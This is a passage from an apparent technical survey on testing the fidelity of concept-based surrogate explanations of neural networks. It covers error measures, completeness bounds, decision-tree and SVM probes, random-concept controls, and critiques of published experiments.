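
For example, a model gives one picture the logits 2, 1 and 0 for car, lorry and bus, which correspond to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A surrogate gives 2, 0 and 1, which swaps the probabilities of lorry and bus. Both rank car first, so fidelity is perfect on this picture. The logit error is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and the probability distance is (0 + 0.155 + 0.155)/2 = 0.155. This swap matters if someone wants to know why lorry was the model's second choice. In Kumar and Ahuja's experiments, one surrogate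 matched the top class on 98.9 per cent of inputs despite an average probability distance of 0.628.

Agreement is scored on both logits and probabilities because each measure can miss differences that the other detects. If the model gives logits of 10, 0 and 0 and the surrogate gives 10, −5 and 0, the average logit error is 1.67, but the probabilities differ by less than 0.0001 because the first class has nearly all the probability in both cases. With 100 classes, a small logit error can accompany a large difference in probabilities. Suppose the model gives one class a logit of 10 and all others 0, while the surrogate gives 0 to all 100. The average logit error is only 0.1, but the model gives the first class a probability of 99.6 per cent and the surrogate gives it 1 per cent. Adding 3 to every logit produces a logit error of 3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

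Stanton and colleagues use another distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one input is Σ p_i log(p_i / p̂_i). It suits neural networks, but with trees it can be infinite, while half the summed difference is never more than 1. When all the training inputs in a leaf have the same output, the tree gives every other class a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives one of those classes a positive probability.

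If the model answered A on 45 of the examples in a tree's leaf and B on the other 5, the leaf gives A a probability of 0.9, even though the model may have given its answer a probability near 1 each time. To compare probabilities fairly, the analyst should fit the tree to the model's probabilities, so that each leaf predicts their average. A linear SVM's output, w · a + b, isn't a probability, and the SVM would need a similar change of target.

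### When reconstruction guarantees completeness

Distances over the whole output also make it possible to prove something about completeness without searching for the best surrogate. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, consider concept scores that come with a decoder, a function that turns the scores back into activations. They define three errors, each the root mean square over a chosen distribution of inputs:

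- Reconstruction error (RE) compares the layer's activations with the decoder's version of them.
- Fidelity error (FE) compares the model's outputs with those its final layers produce from the decoded activations.
- Model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores can achieve.

Their theorem states that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the final layers: a change in the activations can change the output by at most L times as much. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the scores and running the final layers is itself one function of the scores, so the best function can't do worse. The right-hand one follows by applying the Lipschitz condition to each input and averaging. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, these errors compare the surrogate with the model's outputs, so true labels play no part.

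A low reconstruction error guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete, but a high one doesn't show that they are incomplete. Suppose the output is 2z₁ + 0.1z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent activations and z₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. The only concept score is z₁, and the decoder fills in 0 for z₂. The reconstruction error is 1 and L is about 2, so the theorem bounds the output error at about 2. The actual error is only 0.1, because the activation that the concept misses has little effect on the output.

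Kůr and colleagues measured this slack on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, including non-negative factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at the layer just before the final one, and about a tenth after the last block of convolutional layers. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the final layer is insensitive. At the earlier layer, errors in different regions of the picture also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. Training new functions on the concept scores reduced the output error by at most about 9 per cent, so the fixed decoder was close to the best surrogate they found, though a better one may exist because no search can cover every possible function.

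The theorem depends on several assumptions that a typical fidelity test doesn't meet:

- The concept scores need a decoder, and directions fitted to labelled examples don't come with one. An analyst could fit a decoder by regressing the activations on the scores, but a few named concepts will usually reproduce little of the layer, so the bound will be loose.
- The final layers need a finite L. Many common networks have one, but multiplying the limits for successive layers can give a far larger value than necessary.
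- The output must depend on the input only through the chosen layer. In the Minecraft network, connections around the bottleneck break this condition, so even a perfect reconstruction of the bottleneck wouldn't guarantee that its concepts are complete.

The bound also applies to the best possible function of the scores, which may be far too complicated for a shallow tree. It limits numerical errors in the output, so another step is needed to work out how often the surrogate and the model choose the same class. Suppose the outputs are logits and the model's top class leads the next by d. The surrogate can pick a different class only if its error on that input, measured as the length of the vector of logit errors, is at least d/√2. With a fidelity error of 0.5, at most 0.5²/2² = 6.25 per cent of inputs can have an error of 2 or more. On the other inputs, the surrogate can pick a different class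 only where the lead is less than 2.83. If 5 per cent of inputs have such a small lead, the surrogate must match the model's class on at least 88.75 per cent of inputs.

Kůr and colleagues used too few concepts for this kind of guarantee to be useful. With at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes, four of the five methods had an error of about 6 in the predicted class's logit alone.

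## What concept-based trees have recovered in published experiments

Five studies from 2019 to 2022 fitted decision trees to concept scores. Chyung and colleagues, and Mutahar and Miller, explained networks that classify photographs. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) explained networks that classify photographs and drawings of simple shapes. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) explained networks that classify scenes and knee X-rays. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) explained graph neural networks, which take points joined by links as input. None of the five studies explained a language model.

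| Study | Explained model and task | Concepts | Target of the probe | Tree depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chyung and colleagues | ResNet50, 4 kinds of photograph | Yes/no answers, about 200 candidates | Model's output | 5 | 91.3% agreement |
| Mutahar and Miller | ResNet50, 4 to 14 bird species | 5 to 30 graded scores, found without labels | Model's output | 10 | 78.7% agreement |
| Kazhdan and colleagues | Small image networks, 3 or 18 classes of shape | 6 labelled properties | Model's output | Not stated | 100.0% and 99.3% agreement |
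| Kazhdan and colleagues | Inception-v3, 200 bird species | 112 yes/no answers | Model's output | Tree or logistic regression, not stated which | 74.4% agreement |
| Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili | ResNet18, scenes and knee X-rays | Labelled concepts | Model's output | Not stated | No agreement figure |
| Magister and colleagues | Graph networks, 7 datasets | Clusters of activations, usually 10 or 30 | True labels | Not stated | 67.8% to 100% accuracy |

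### High agreement on easy tasks

Chyung and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last layer to tell flowers, dogs, cars and people apart. Their concepts came from BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,189 concepts, including colours, materials and scenes. They dropped concepts with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left about 200, and then discarded every concept detector that was less than 75 per cent accurate.

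A tree of depth 5 agreed with the network on 91.3 per cent of pictures. Agreement rose steeply over the first few levels and flattened beyond ten. Trees deeper than 5 did little better on this four-class task, which is encouraging because shallower trees are easier to read.

The paper gives neither the network's own accuracy nor the share of each class, so it's hard to tell how much of the 91.3 per cent is specific to this network. Cars and dogs look very different, and a good network will rarely misclassify them. A tree fitted to the true labels would probably also classify pictures with a "wheel" as "car". Without that comparison, the result mainly shows that the layer's activations support concept detectors good enough to sort four easy classes.

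Kazhdan and colleagues chose a task where they knew the right explanation in advance. They used dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of white shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position. One network classified the images by shape (square, ellipse or heart), and another had a separate class for each of the 18 combinations of shape and size. Both networks classified every test image correctly. The extracted models agreed with the first network on 100.0 per cent of test images and with the second on 99.3 per cent.

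The high scores are unsurprising because the concepts define the classes. If the output is "heart" and one of the concepts is "shape", the tree can predict the output almost directly from that concept. The experiment is more useful as a check on the procedure. Although the detectors had concept labels for only 100 images, they were accurate for the properties each task required and poor for the others. An analyst who didn't know the task could therefore have guessed which properties the network had learned.

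### Lower agreement on birds

Mutahar and Miller used concepts from ICE, which factorises activations into non-negative parts. They varied the number of concepts and the number of bird species, and averaged the results over ten groups of species at each setting. Trees of depth 10 matched the network's decisions on 78.7 per cent of pictures, while a linear surrogate matched them on 88.9 per cent.

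The linear surrogate had a large advantage because its weights came directly from the explained network. After the layer that Mutahar and Miller studied, a ResNet50 only averages the activations over the image and computes a weighted sum for each class. The linear surrogate does the same with activations rebuilt from the concept scores, so its errors come from information lost in the factorisation. The tree had to learn its rule from examples and approximate weighted sums with yes/no tests. The ten-point gap therefore comes mostly from using a tree and is not evidence that the concepts are inadequate.

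With only five concepts, the order reversed, and the tree agreed with the network more often than the linear surrogate did. As the number of species grew, the linear surrogate's agreement fell to 20 per cent or less, while the tree's stayed above 50 per cent. The five scores still held useful information about the output, but the network's own weights no longer produced the right class when applied to the rebuilt activations. Testing only the linear surrogate would therefore have led to a badly low estimate of how much information the scores contained.

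Mutahar and Miller also trained trees on the true species, and these were right on 78.7 per cent of pictures. The network was right on 97.75 per cent, so its output differs from the true species on only 2.25 per cent. The trees trained on species must therefore have agreed with the network on between 76.4 and 80.9 per cent of pictures. Training on the network's output raised agreement by at most about 2.3 points, and possibly not at all. Almost all of the resulting tree's fidelity would be expected from any tree that had learned to recognise the birds.

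Kazhdan and colleagues' bird experiment was harder because it used all 200 species and a network that was right only 82.7 per cent of the time. The concepts described features such as wing colour and beak shape. The extracted model agreed with the network on 74.4 per cent of test pictures. They compared this with a concept bottleneck model that another group had trained to recognise the species from predicted concepts. That model agreed with the network on 77.5 per cent, although it wasn't trained to imitate the network. Naming every species correctly, without any knowledge of the network, would have given 82.7 per cent agreement.

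Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that the listed concepts can't explain the network's behaviour because it must rely on information outside them. But they also found that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could identify 96.4 per cent of the birds from human labels for those concepts. The network identified 82.7 per cent, so if the test pictures were the same, the two must have agreed on at least 82.7 + 96.4 − 100 = 79.1 per cent. That is almost five points more than the extracted model's agreement with the network when it used detected concepts, even though the classifier was trained to predict the species and not the network's output. So at least part of the extracted model's shortfall came from wrong concept values rather than missing concepts.

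They also gave the bottleneck model the true values of its most important concepts, and its accuracy rose substantially. They concluded from this that no model could have learned the necessary concept information from the data. That seems too strong, since a model with a different design or training method might have succeeded.

### What people could do with the tree

Mutahar and Miller also tested whether people could use the explanations. They had 70 participants after excluding incomplete and hurried responses. Half saw trees and half saw linear explanations. Each participant studied three worked examples, then predicted which of four species the network would choose for each of six new pictures.

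People with trees were right 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for people with linear explanations. The published standard deviations imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 23 points for the difference, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. The tree group was also more confident, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for the linear group, and took about as long. It rated its explanations more satisfying and sufficient. The differences in understanding, completeness and trust weren't statistically significant.

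So people made better predictions with the lower-fidelity surrogate. The layout may be part of the reason, since a tree shows all four species in one diagram, while the linear explanation lists concepts and weights separately for each species. The result supports the case for giving up some fidelity to get a rule that people can follow.

The study had no group that made predictions without an explanation, so the results can't show how much either explanation helped. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, but participants may have done better than that just by comparing the birds with the sample pictures. The results also don't show that people learned anything about the network rather than just how to recognise the species, because the network was nearly always right.

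### Labels in place of decisions

Magister and colleagues grouped the activations of a graph network into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. A decision tree then predicted a class from each input's cluster. They called the tree's accuracy "completeness" but, unlike Yeh and colleagues, didn't rescale it.

On the BA-Grid dataset, the score was 1.000 while the network's accuracy was 0.952. The paper's appendix states that the tree learned from the "provided class labels", which are the true ones, so the tree was right even where the network was wrong. If both figures come from the same test data, the tree agreed with the network on 95.2 per cent of it. Had the tree learned the network's outputs instead, a score of 1.000 would mean that it reproduced every one of the network's mistakes.

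The appendix also swaps the accuracies that the main text gives for two networks, listing 0.990 for BA-Grid and 0.952 for another dataset, BA-Community. The tree is more accurate than the network on BA-Grid whichever figure is correct, so it recovered the labels there rather than the network's decisions.

BA-Community had the lowest score, 0.678. The main text gives the network's accuracy there as 0.990, so its outputs differ from the true labels on only 1 per cent of points, and it makes little difference which of the two the tree is scored against. The tree's agreement with the network must lie between 66.8 and 68.8 per cent. If the network's accuracy is 0.952, as the appendix gives it, the range widens to between 63.0 and 72.6 per cent.

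The dataset joins two large random graphs, each with small house-shaped groups of five points attached. The network has to predict which graph a point belongs to and whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside the houses. Magister and colleagues attribute the low score to the points outside the houses, which dominated the clusters. They also found a cluster that mixed top and bottom points. A more powerful probe couldn't have separated the two kinds, because it would have received the same cluster number for both.

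The number of clusters also affects the score. On BA-Shapes, a simpler dataset with one random graph, 5 clusters gave 0.810, 10 gave 0.964 and 15 gave 0.956. Clusters can score well without making sense to people. On BA-Grid, a different clustering method also scored 1.000, but Magister and colleagues found its clusters mixed and harder to interpret.

### Finding the cause of a low score

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili suggest that low agreement between a tree and the network may mean the network uses information missing from the list of concepts, and that adding concepts could help. They also note that a tree's faithfulness depends on the accuracy of its concept detectors. They didn't publish agreement figures for their own trees, so readers can't apply this advice to those trees. One tree predicts whether a scene network will classify a photograph as "zen garden", one of 365 classes. If the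 network chose that class for one photograph in 365, a tree that always predicted "no" would agree with it 99.7 per cent of the time.

Another published tree predicts the grade, from 0 to 4, that a network will give for the severity of knee arthritis. More signs of disease usually lead to a higher grade, as a doctor would expect. This makes the tree medically plausible, but it could still disagree with the network.

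A tree of depth 5 might agree with a network on 70 per cent of held-out pictures, where always guessing the most common output would give 40 per cent. Low agreement can come from a missing concept, a poor detector, the wrong layer or a weak probe. An analyst can separate these causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

The probe is the easiest part to change because doing so requires no new labels. The analyst fits a stronger classifier, such as a large collection of trees, to the same concept scores. If agreement on held-out pictures rises to 92 per cent, the shallow tree was the main problem. If it reaches only 73 per cent, the scores are probably missing information. The analyst should keep the stronger classifier for the remaining checks, since a shallow tree may be unable to use better concepts.

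Next, the analyst replaces the detected concept values with human labels in both the training and test data, then refits the classifier. Kazhdan and colleagues did this in their bird experiment, but they measured accuracy on the true species. A fidelity test must use the network's output as the target instead. If agreement with the network rises from 73 to 90 per cent, the list of concepts is largely adequate and errors in the detected values caused the lower agreement.

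In this check, agreement can rise even if the network never detected the concepts, because human labels may predict the true class very well and an accurate network usually outputs the true class. The analyst should therefore also check whether agreement rises on the pictures the network gets wrong.

Even when each detector is accurate on average, the probe can often receive at least one wrong value. Kazhdan and colleagues give the example of two detectors that are each 90 per cent accurate: if they never fail on the same picture, 20 per cent of pictures have at least one wrong value. The problem grows with the number of concepts. If 112 detectors were each 99 per cent accurate and their errors were independent, all of them would be right on only 32 per cent of pictures. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore measure the share of pictures with at least a given number of wrong concepts. In their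 bird experiment, a quarter of the test pictures had at least four.

It also helps to look at the pictures that a detector scores highest. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili did this for detectors from an earlier method and found that those for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all responded to dirt fields, such as a horse racing track. A tree that split on the "elephant" score would therefore be splitting on dirt fields.

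Poor concept values may also be due to the choice of layer, which the analyst can test by refitting the detectors at other layers. In Chyung and colleagues' network, the third of four blocks gave both the best detectors and the best trees. On BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues' score rose from 0.612 at the first layer to 0.752 at the second and 0.964 at the third. The layer can also differ by concept. Kazhdan and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest detection error for each one.

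Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili start at the last layer and work backwards until they can detect the concept. They argue that a network may merge specific concepts into broader ones, so a late layer may no longer distinguish a stethoscope from other medical instruments. Using an earlier layer can recover the specific concept, but the network may have discarded it because the output didn't depend on it.

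If no layer works, the detector may be too simple. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs with the matching word printed on each picture. With a linear detector for the printed word "cat" at the third layer, they couldn't see that the word and the class "dog" were mutually exclusive. The relationship became clear when they used a copy of the network's later layers as the detector, starting from the trained weights.

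They argue that if even this detector fails, the concept can't have influenced the output, because the later layers have no way to extract it. That holds only if training finds the best weights for the detector, and with few examples it may not. If the detector succeeds, it may be because it is flexible enough to construct a concept the network never computes.

If the strong classifier still does badly with human labels, say at 75 per cent in the example, the most likely cause is a missing concept. Comparing pictures that have identical concept labels but different outputs may show what the list leaves out, which could be a new concept or a matter of degree that a yes/no label doesn't record. The analyst can then add the candidate to the list and check whether agreement rises on pictures that weren't used to find it.

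## High scores from random or meaningless concepts

Adding concepts to a probe can raise its fidelity, or agreement with the model, even when the new concepts are meaningless. A random direction in activation space has no name and isn't derived from examples, but every input still gets a score on it. With enough of these scores, a simple classifier can reproduce the model's output. A fidelity of 93 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the fidelity random directions would give on the same test.

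### Why random directions can pass

Suppose a layer has three activations, and the third always equals the sum of the first two. The first activation is a good "wheel" score, and the model outputs A when that activation is positive and B otherwise. An analyst ignores "wheel" and scores inputs on two arbitrary directions, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). An input with activations (2, 1, 3) gets the scores s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 5.

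Neither score means anything, but together they determine the input. The first activation is (2s₂ − s₁)/3 = 2, the second is (2s₁ − s₂)/3 = 1, and the third is their sum. The model therefore outputs A exactly when 2s₂ − s₁ is positive. A linear SVM can learn this rule with weights of −1 on s₁ and 2 on s₂, and it will then match the model on every input.

Two scores are enough because the three activations vary in only two independent ways. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a general version. If the activations a lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, then a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are a basis for the subspace. K random directions, stacked as the rows of a matrix P, give the scores

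c = Pa = PUz.

When K is at least m, we can be practically certain of recovering z as (PU)⁺c, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that aren't square. If the model's last layer computes its logits as Wa, then WU(PU)⁺c gives the same logits. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the random scores, so a linear decoder is enough.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface, not in a flat subspace, but the surface often has far fewer dimensions than the layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a theorem by Baraniuk and Wakin on how many random directions are needed to preserve all distances on such a surface. The number grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations in the layer. Strongly curved surfaces need more directions, and decoding them may take a classifier with a curved boundary,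 such as an SVM with a radial kernel.

Very few random directions may be enough to predict the decisions of a model with few output classes. The late layers of a well-trained network tend to gather the inputs of each class into a cluster. In a four-class model, the centres of these clusters span at most three dimensions, so ten random directions could be plenty.

### Learned concepts against random projections

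Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These models score a frozen, trained network's activations on a set of concepts, then use a new classifier to predict labels from the scores. Here the classifier was a single linear layer, trained on the true labels with a penalty that favors using few concepts. The experiments therefore measure accuracy on the task, not agreement with the original network.

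The experiments covered photographs of 200 bird species, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (10 and 100 classes), and Elements, a set of generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. On each dataset, adding more random directions brought accuracy closer to that of a classifier that used the whole layer. Learned concepts, whether from labelled pictures or from models that connect images with text, did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. The paper shows these comparisons only in graphs, so readers have to judge the margin by eye. A reproduction study by Midavaine and colleagues had already found that random concepts can perform well in such models.

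In the same experiments, a linear decoder reconstructed the original activations from the random scores, with steadily less error as the number of directions rose. This matters for fidelity tests because scores that determine the activations also determine what the original network computes from them. If anything, the network's output is easier to predict than the true label, because the output is an exact function of the layer's activations, provided that no connections bypass the layer, and the true label usually isn't.

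### A rule that can't adapt

A fitted classifier can predict classes well from a concept score even when the score is labelled with the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this on Elements by replacing the fitted classifier with a fixed rule, the correct mapping from true concepts to classes. Under this rule, a picture that scores as red, striped and square is classified correctly only if it is a red striped square. Random guessing among the 36 classes would be right 2.8 per cent of the time.

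| How the concept detectors were trained | Concept accuracy on the task | Fitted classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP, an image-and-text model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

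The fitted classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not show that some of the concepts were badly wrong. Average concept accuracy was also misleading. Grounding DINO's concepts were right 85 per cent of the time, but the fixed rule barely beat guessing when it used them. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Because most concepts are absent from any one picture, a detector that usually marks concepts as absent can be right most of the time and still be useless for identifying the object.

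Random mistakes in the concept labels did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training. Mistakes do more harm when they depend on what the picture shows, for example when a labelling model marks a boat wherever there is water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for linear concept detectors trained in the standard ways, label errors don't change the result if they are uncorrelated with the activations. They suggest ranking sources of labels by this correlation. The ranking isn't enough on its own, because it favoured Grounding DINO, which had a lower correlation than CLIP (0.142 against 0.152) but whose concepts did worst under the fixed rule.

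They also offer a check for concept directions fitted on one collection of pictures and used on another. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the distance between the collections is roughly

2(1 − 2ε),

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. This distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' loss of accuracy on Elements, and above 0.85 in a comparison between bird photographs and BRODEN. It needs no concept labels for the pictures on which the model works.

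An analyst could test fidelity with a fixed rule by fitting the tree to predict the model's output from human concept labels, then running it on the detected concepts without refitting. Random directions would score poorly because the tree would not have been fitted to decode them. However, harmless differences between the human labels and the detectors' scores, such as a slightly different threshold for "wheel", will also lower the measured fidelity.

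### Random explanations of a ResNet-50

Kumar and Ahuja used random concepts to test the surrogates themselves. A sound measure should give a perfect explanation a perfect score, and lower scores as explanations become more random. They built the explanations for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 101 classes of the Caltech-101 dataset.

The perfect explanation came from the network's last layer, which computes the logit for class i as the dot product of the activations with a weight vector f_i, plus a constant. Each class has one concept, whose direction is f_i scaled to length 1 and whose importance is the original length of f_i. Multiplying the concept score by the importance and adding the constant gives the exact logit. A partly random explanation kept these directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. A fully random explanation also drew the directions at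 random.

Three surrogates then predicted the network's outputs. One is a small neural network trained to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, as in Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure. Another rebuilds the activations without training, as in Zhang and colleagues' ICE method. The third, SURF (for "surrogate faithfulness"), multiplies each concept score by its importance and sums the results for each class. The table shows how often each surrogate chose the same class as the network, averaged over ten runs.

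| Explanation | Learned surrogate | Rebuilding without training | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Fully random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The learned surrogate got the order backwards. Kumar and Ahuja don't explain why, but details in their appendix rule out one explanation, that the surrogate couldn't represent the right answer. The surrogate takes one score per class, passes it through a hidden layer of 500 units, and produces 2,048 activations, which the network's last layer turns into that class's logit. It could have copied the network exactly by multiplying every score by one fixed vector u, chosen so that the dot product of u with each f_i equals the length of f_i. These are 101 conditions on the 2,048 entries of u, so a solution exists unless some class vectors are linear combinations of others.

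The 9.0 per cent must therefore come from training that failed to find a good solution. A likely cause is the starting learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for Adam, the training algorithm used. The same surrogate trained on a different loss scored about 6 per cent on all three explanations, which also suggests a training problem.

It is less clear how the surrogate reached 97.6 per cent on random concepts. Its logits were wrong by 168 on average, compared with about 3 for the other two surrogates on the same explanation, so it usually picked the same class as the network without closely reproducing the network's logits. The experiment is weak evidence that random concepts tend to beat good ones, since a better-trained surrogate would presumably have scored well on the perfect explanation too. But it shows that a fitted surrogate can agree with a network on nearly every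 input even when the concepts are meaningless, and that its score can depend more on the training settings than on the concepts.

The partly random explanation also shows that top-class agreement can reveal little. With arbitrary importances, SURF still chose the network's class 97.5 per cent of the time, probably because the winning class usually had a large lead. But the distance between SURF's probabilities and the network's was 0.862, close to the 0.883 of the fully random explanation. Rebuilding without training scored 100 per cent because that surrogate never uses the importances, so its score can't show whether they are wrong.

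### Surrogates with nothing to fit

Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate to be simple, to use every part of the explanation that a reader sees, and to be judged on its errors across all classes. SURF has no fitted parameters, so it can't compensate for bad concepts by learning to decode them. It computes the output from the concept scores in about 200 arithmetic operations, compared with 205 million for the learned surrogate.

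They used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts without labels, all on the same ResNet-50 with five concepts per class. These are the results for four of those methods, alongside the fully random explanation.

| Method | Same top class | Probability distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
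| Fully random | 1.3% | 0.883 |

CRAFT repeats ICE's factorisation to split concepts into finer ones, and ConceptSHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method. The random row shows the results for a meaningless explanation, as a baseline for the other figures. CRAFT agreed with the network on nine in ten pictures, but its probabilities were hardly closer to the network's than the random explanation's were. The comparison is slightly uneven because the random explanation had one concept per class instead of five.

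Kumar and Ahuja give a plausible reason why agreement was high but the probabilities were poor. ICE and CRAFT find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. The concepts can then identify their own class but give unreliable scores to pictures of the other 100 classes, and all of those scores are used to calculate the probabilities. ICE's top-class agreement was also much higher on a VGG11 (93.7 per cent) than on an InceptionV3 (50.3 per cent), although the probability distance was about 0.6 on both.

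Under SURF, at least one of the two error measures barely improved or got worse for four of the seven methods as the number of concepts grew. A fitted linear classifier, by contrast, tends to improve with extra directions, even random ones.

SURF works only at the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum of activations. The mapping from earlier layers to the output is nonlinear, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work. SURF also requires an importance value for each concept and class, which a plain list of scores like the one in the Minecraft study doesn't provide. An analyst can fit a tree or an SVM to any layer and any list of scores, so a fitted probe is the practical choice for most fidelity tests. It should be compared with a random baseline to account for what the probe can learn from meaningless concepts.

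### Running a random-concept control

The control repeats the whole fidelity test with random directions in place of the named ones:

1. Draw as many random directions as there are named concepts, in the same layer.
2. Score every input on them, with the same scaling or rounding.
3. Fit the same kind of probe, with the same settings and the same split of the data.
4. Repeat with new directions, at least 19 times, and compare the named concepts with the whole set of results.

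If the named concepts were no better than random ones, they would rank first out of 20 only one time in 20. The size of the gap in fidelity matters as much as the rank. With a fidelity of 93 per cent for the named concepts and 91 per cent for typical random ones, almost any ten numbers from the layer would have predicted the model's decisions about as well.

A purely random direction may be too weak a control, since the activations may hardly vary along it. A stronger control fits each direction to two random sets of pictures, using the same method as for the real concepts. With yes/no concepts, the analyst should also set each threshold so that the random concept is present about as often as the named one it replaces. Otherwise, a named concept could score higher just because it divides the inputs more evenly.

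The Minecraft study needed this control more than most studies do because its network has a deliberately narrow bottleneck, and ten random directions might retain most of the information in it. If the bottleneck had only ten dimensions, any ten independent directions would retain all of that information, and a linear SVM with no limit on its weights could perform exactly as well with them as with the named concepts.

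If random directions give the same fidelity as the named concepts, fidelity can't distinguish good concepts from bad ones in that layer with that probe. The named concepts could still be correct, as they all are in the first row of the Elements table, where enough random directions could also support a perfect classifier. Even if the named concepts give clearly higher fidelity, that doesn't show that their names are right, because an "elephant" score that responds to dirt fields could easily predict more of the output than a random direction does.

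### Random outputs as a test of the probe

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks, which use randomised labels. In their part-of-speech experiments, each distinct word got a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A hypothetical probe that scores 97 per cent on real tags and 92 on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 95 and 70 has a selectivity of 25, so its success on the real task is more informative.

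Shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs doesn't work as a control for a fidelity probe. The shuffled outputs follow no rule that generalizes, so even a huge probe would score at chance on held-out inputs, and its ability to memorize would go undetected. The random outputs have to be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as words in text.

With yes/no concepts, each combination of concept values can take the place of a word. Ten concepts give up to 1,024 combinations. The analyst assigns A or B to each combination by coin toss, relabels the inputs to match, and refits the probe. If the combinations are equally common, a tree of depth 3 can group them into only eight leaves and will agree with the random labels on only a few per cent more than half of the inputs. A linear SVM, with ten weights and an offset, will also stay close to half. A fully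 grown tree or a radial SVM with a large γ can reach 100 per cent if the training data include every combination. High fidelity from either of those on the real outputs would therefore be weak evidence that the concepts support a simple rule.

Graded scores rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst would first have to group inputs with similar scores and then give each group a random output.

A probe can pass this test and still score highly with meaningless concepts. The linear SVM can't memorise 1,024 coin tosses, but given enough random directions, it can rebuild the weighted sum that the model's last layer computes. A fidelity test therefore needs both random outputs, to show how much a probe can memorise, and random directions, to show how much it can decode.

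### Do shallow trees resist random directions?

Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to random directions, and Kumar and Ahuja fitted a neural network. Neither study used a decision tree. A shallow tree would arguably be less likely than an SVM to score highly on random or meaningless concepts, but this still needs to be tested.

Shallow trees are bad at decoding random directions because this requires combining many scores at once. In the three-activation example, a single split on "wheel" matches the model perfectly. A tree that receives only s₁ and s₂ has to approximate the slanted boundary 2s₂ = s₁ with a staircase of splits, while the SVM can represent it directly.

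The difference should grow with the size of the layer. Suppose the activations are normally distributed and vary equally and independently in 100 directions, and the model's output depends only on the sign of the activation along one of them. With 100 random directions, a linear SVM can in principle recover the rule exactly. The best single random direction will typically have a correlation of only about 0.27 with the one that determines the output, so a tree with one split would agree with the model on about 59 per cent of inputs. A depth of 3 would add a few percentage points. Choosing from 10,000 random directions instead of 100 would raise the one-split tree's agreement to only about 63 per cent.

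The argument fails when the classes are far apart. For example, suppose a layer has 512 activations, each class has a standard deviation of 1 unit along every axis, and the centres of two classes are 100 units apart, about three times the distance between two typical pictures of the same class. Along a random direction, the centres will typically be about 4.4 units apart, and one split halfway between them will agree with a two-class model about 99 per cent of the time. Late layers of networks trained on easy tasks may well separate classes this widely. A shallow tree is therefore likely to be safest in earlier layers or on tasks with many similar classes, and its score should be compared with the score from random concepts in any case.

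If the argument is right, comparing the probes is informative. For example, if named concepts beat random directions by 30 points with a tree but by only 2 with a linear SVM, that would suggest that the individual concept scores are useful to a reader, even though the model's decisions could be decoded from the layer as a whole without them.

### Concepts that score well and don't help a reader

Another way to catch meaningless concepts is to ask people to predict the model's decisions from the concepts, because people can't invert a matrix of random scores in their heads. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to networks that classify text, but uses language models instead of people because human studies are expensive.

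The reader first gets a description of the task and may also get the most important concepts for each class. It then studies examples of the network's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the network's output on new texts without seeing their concepts, which could reveal that output. The score is the share of predictions that match the network's output, so it measures fidelity with the reader in place of the tree or SVM.

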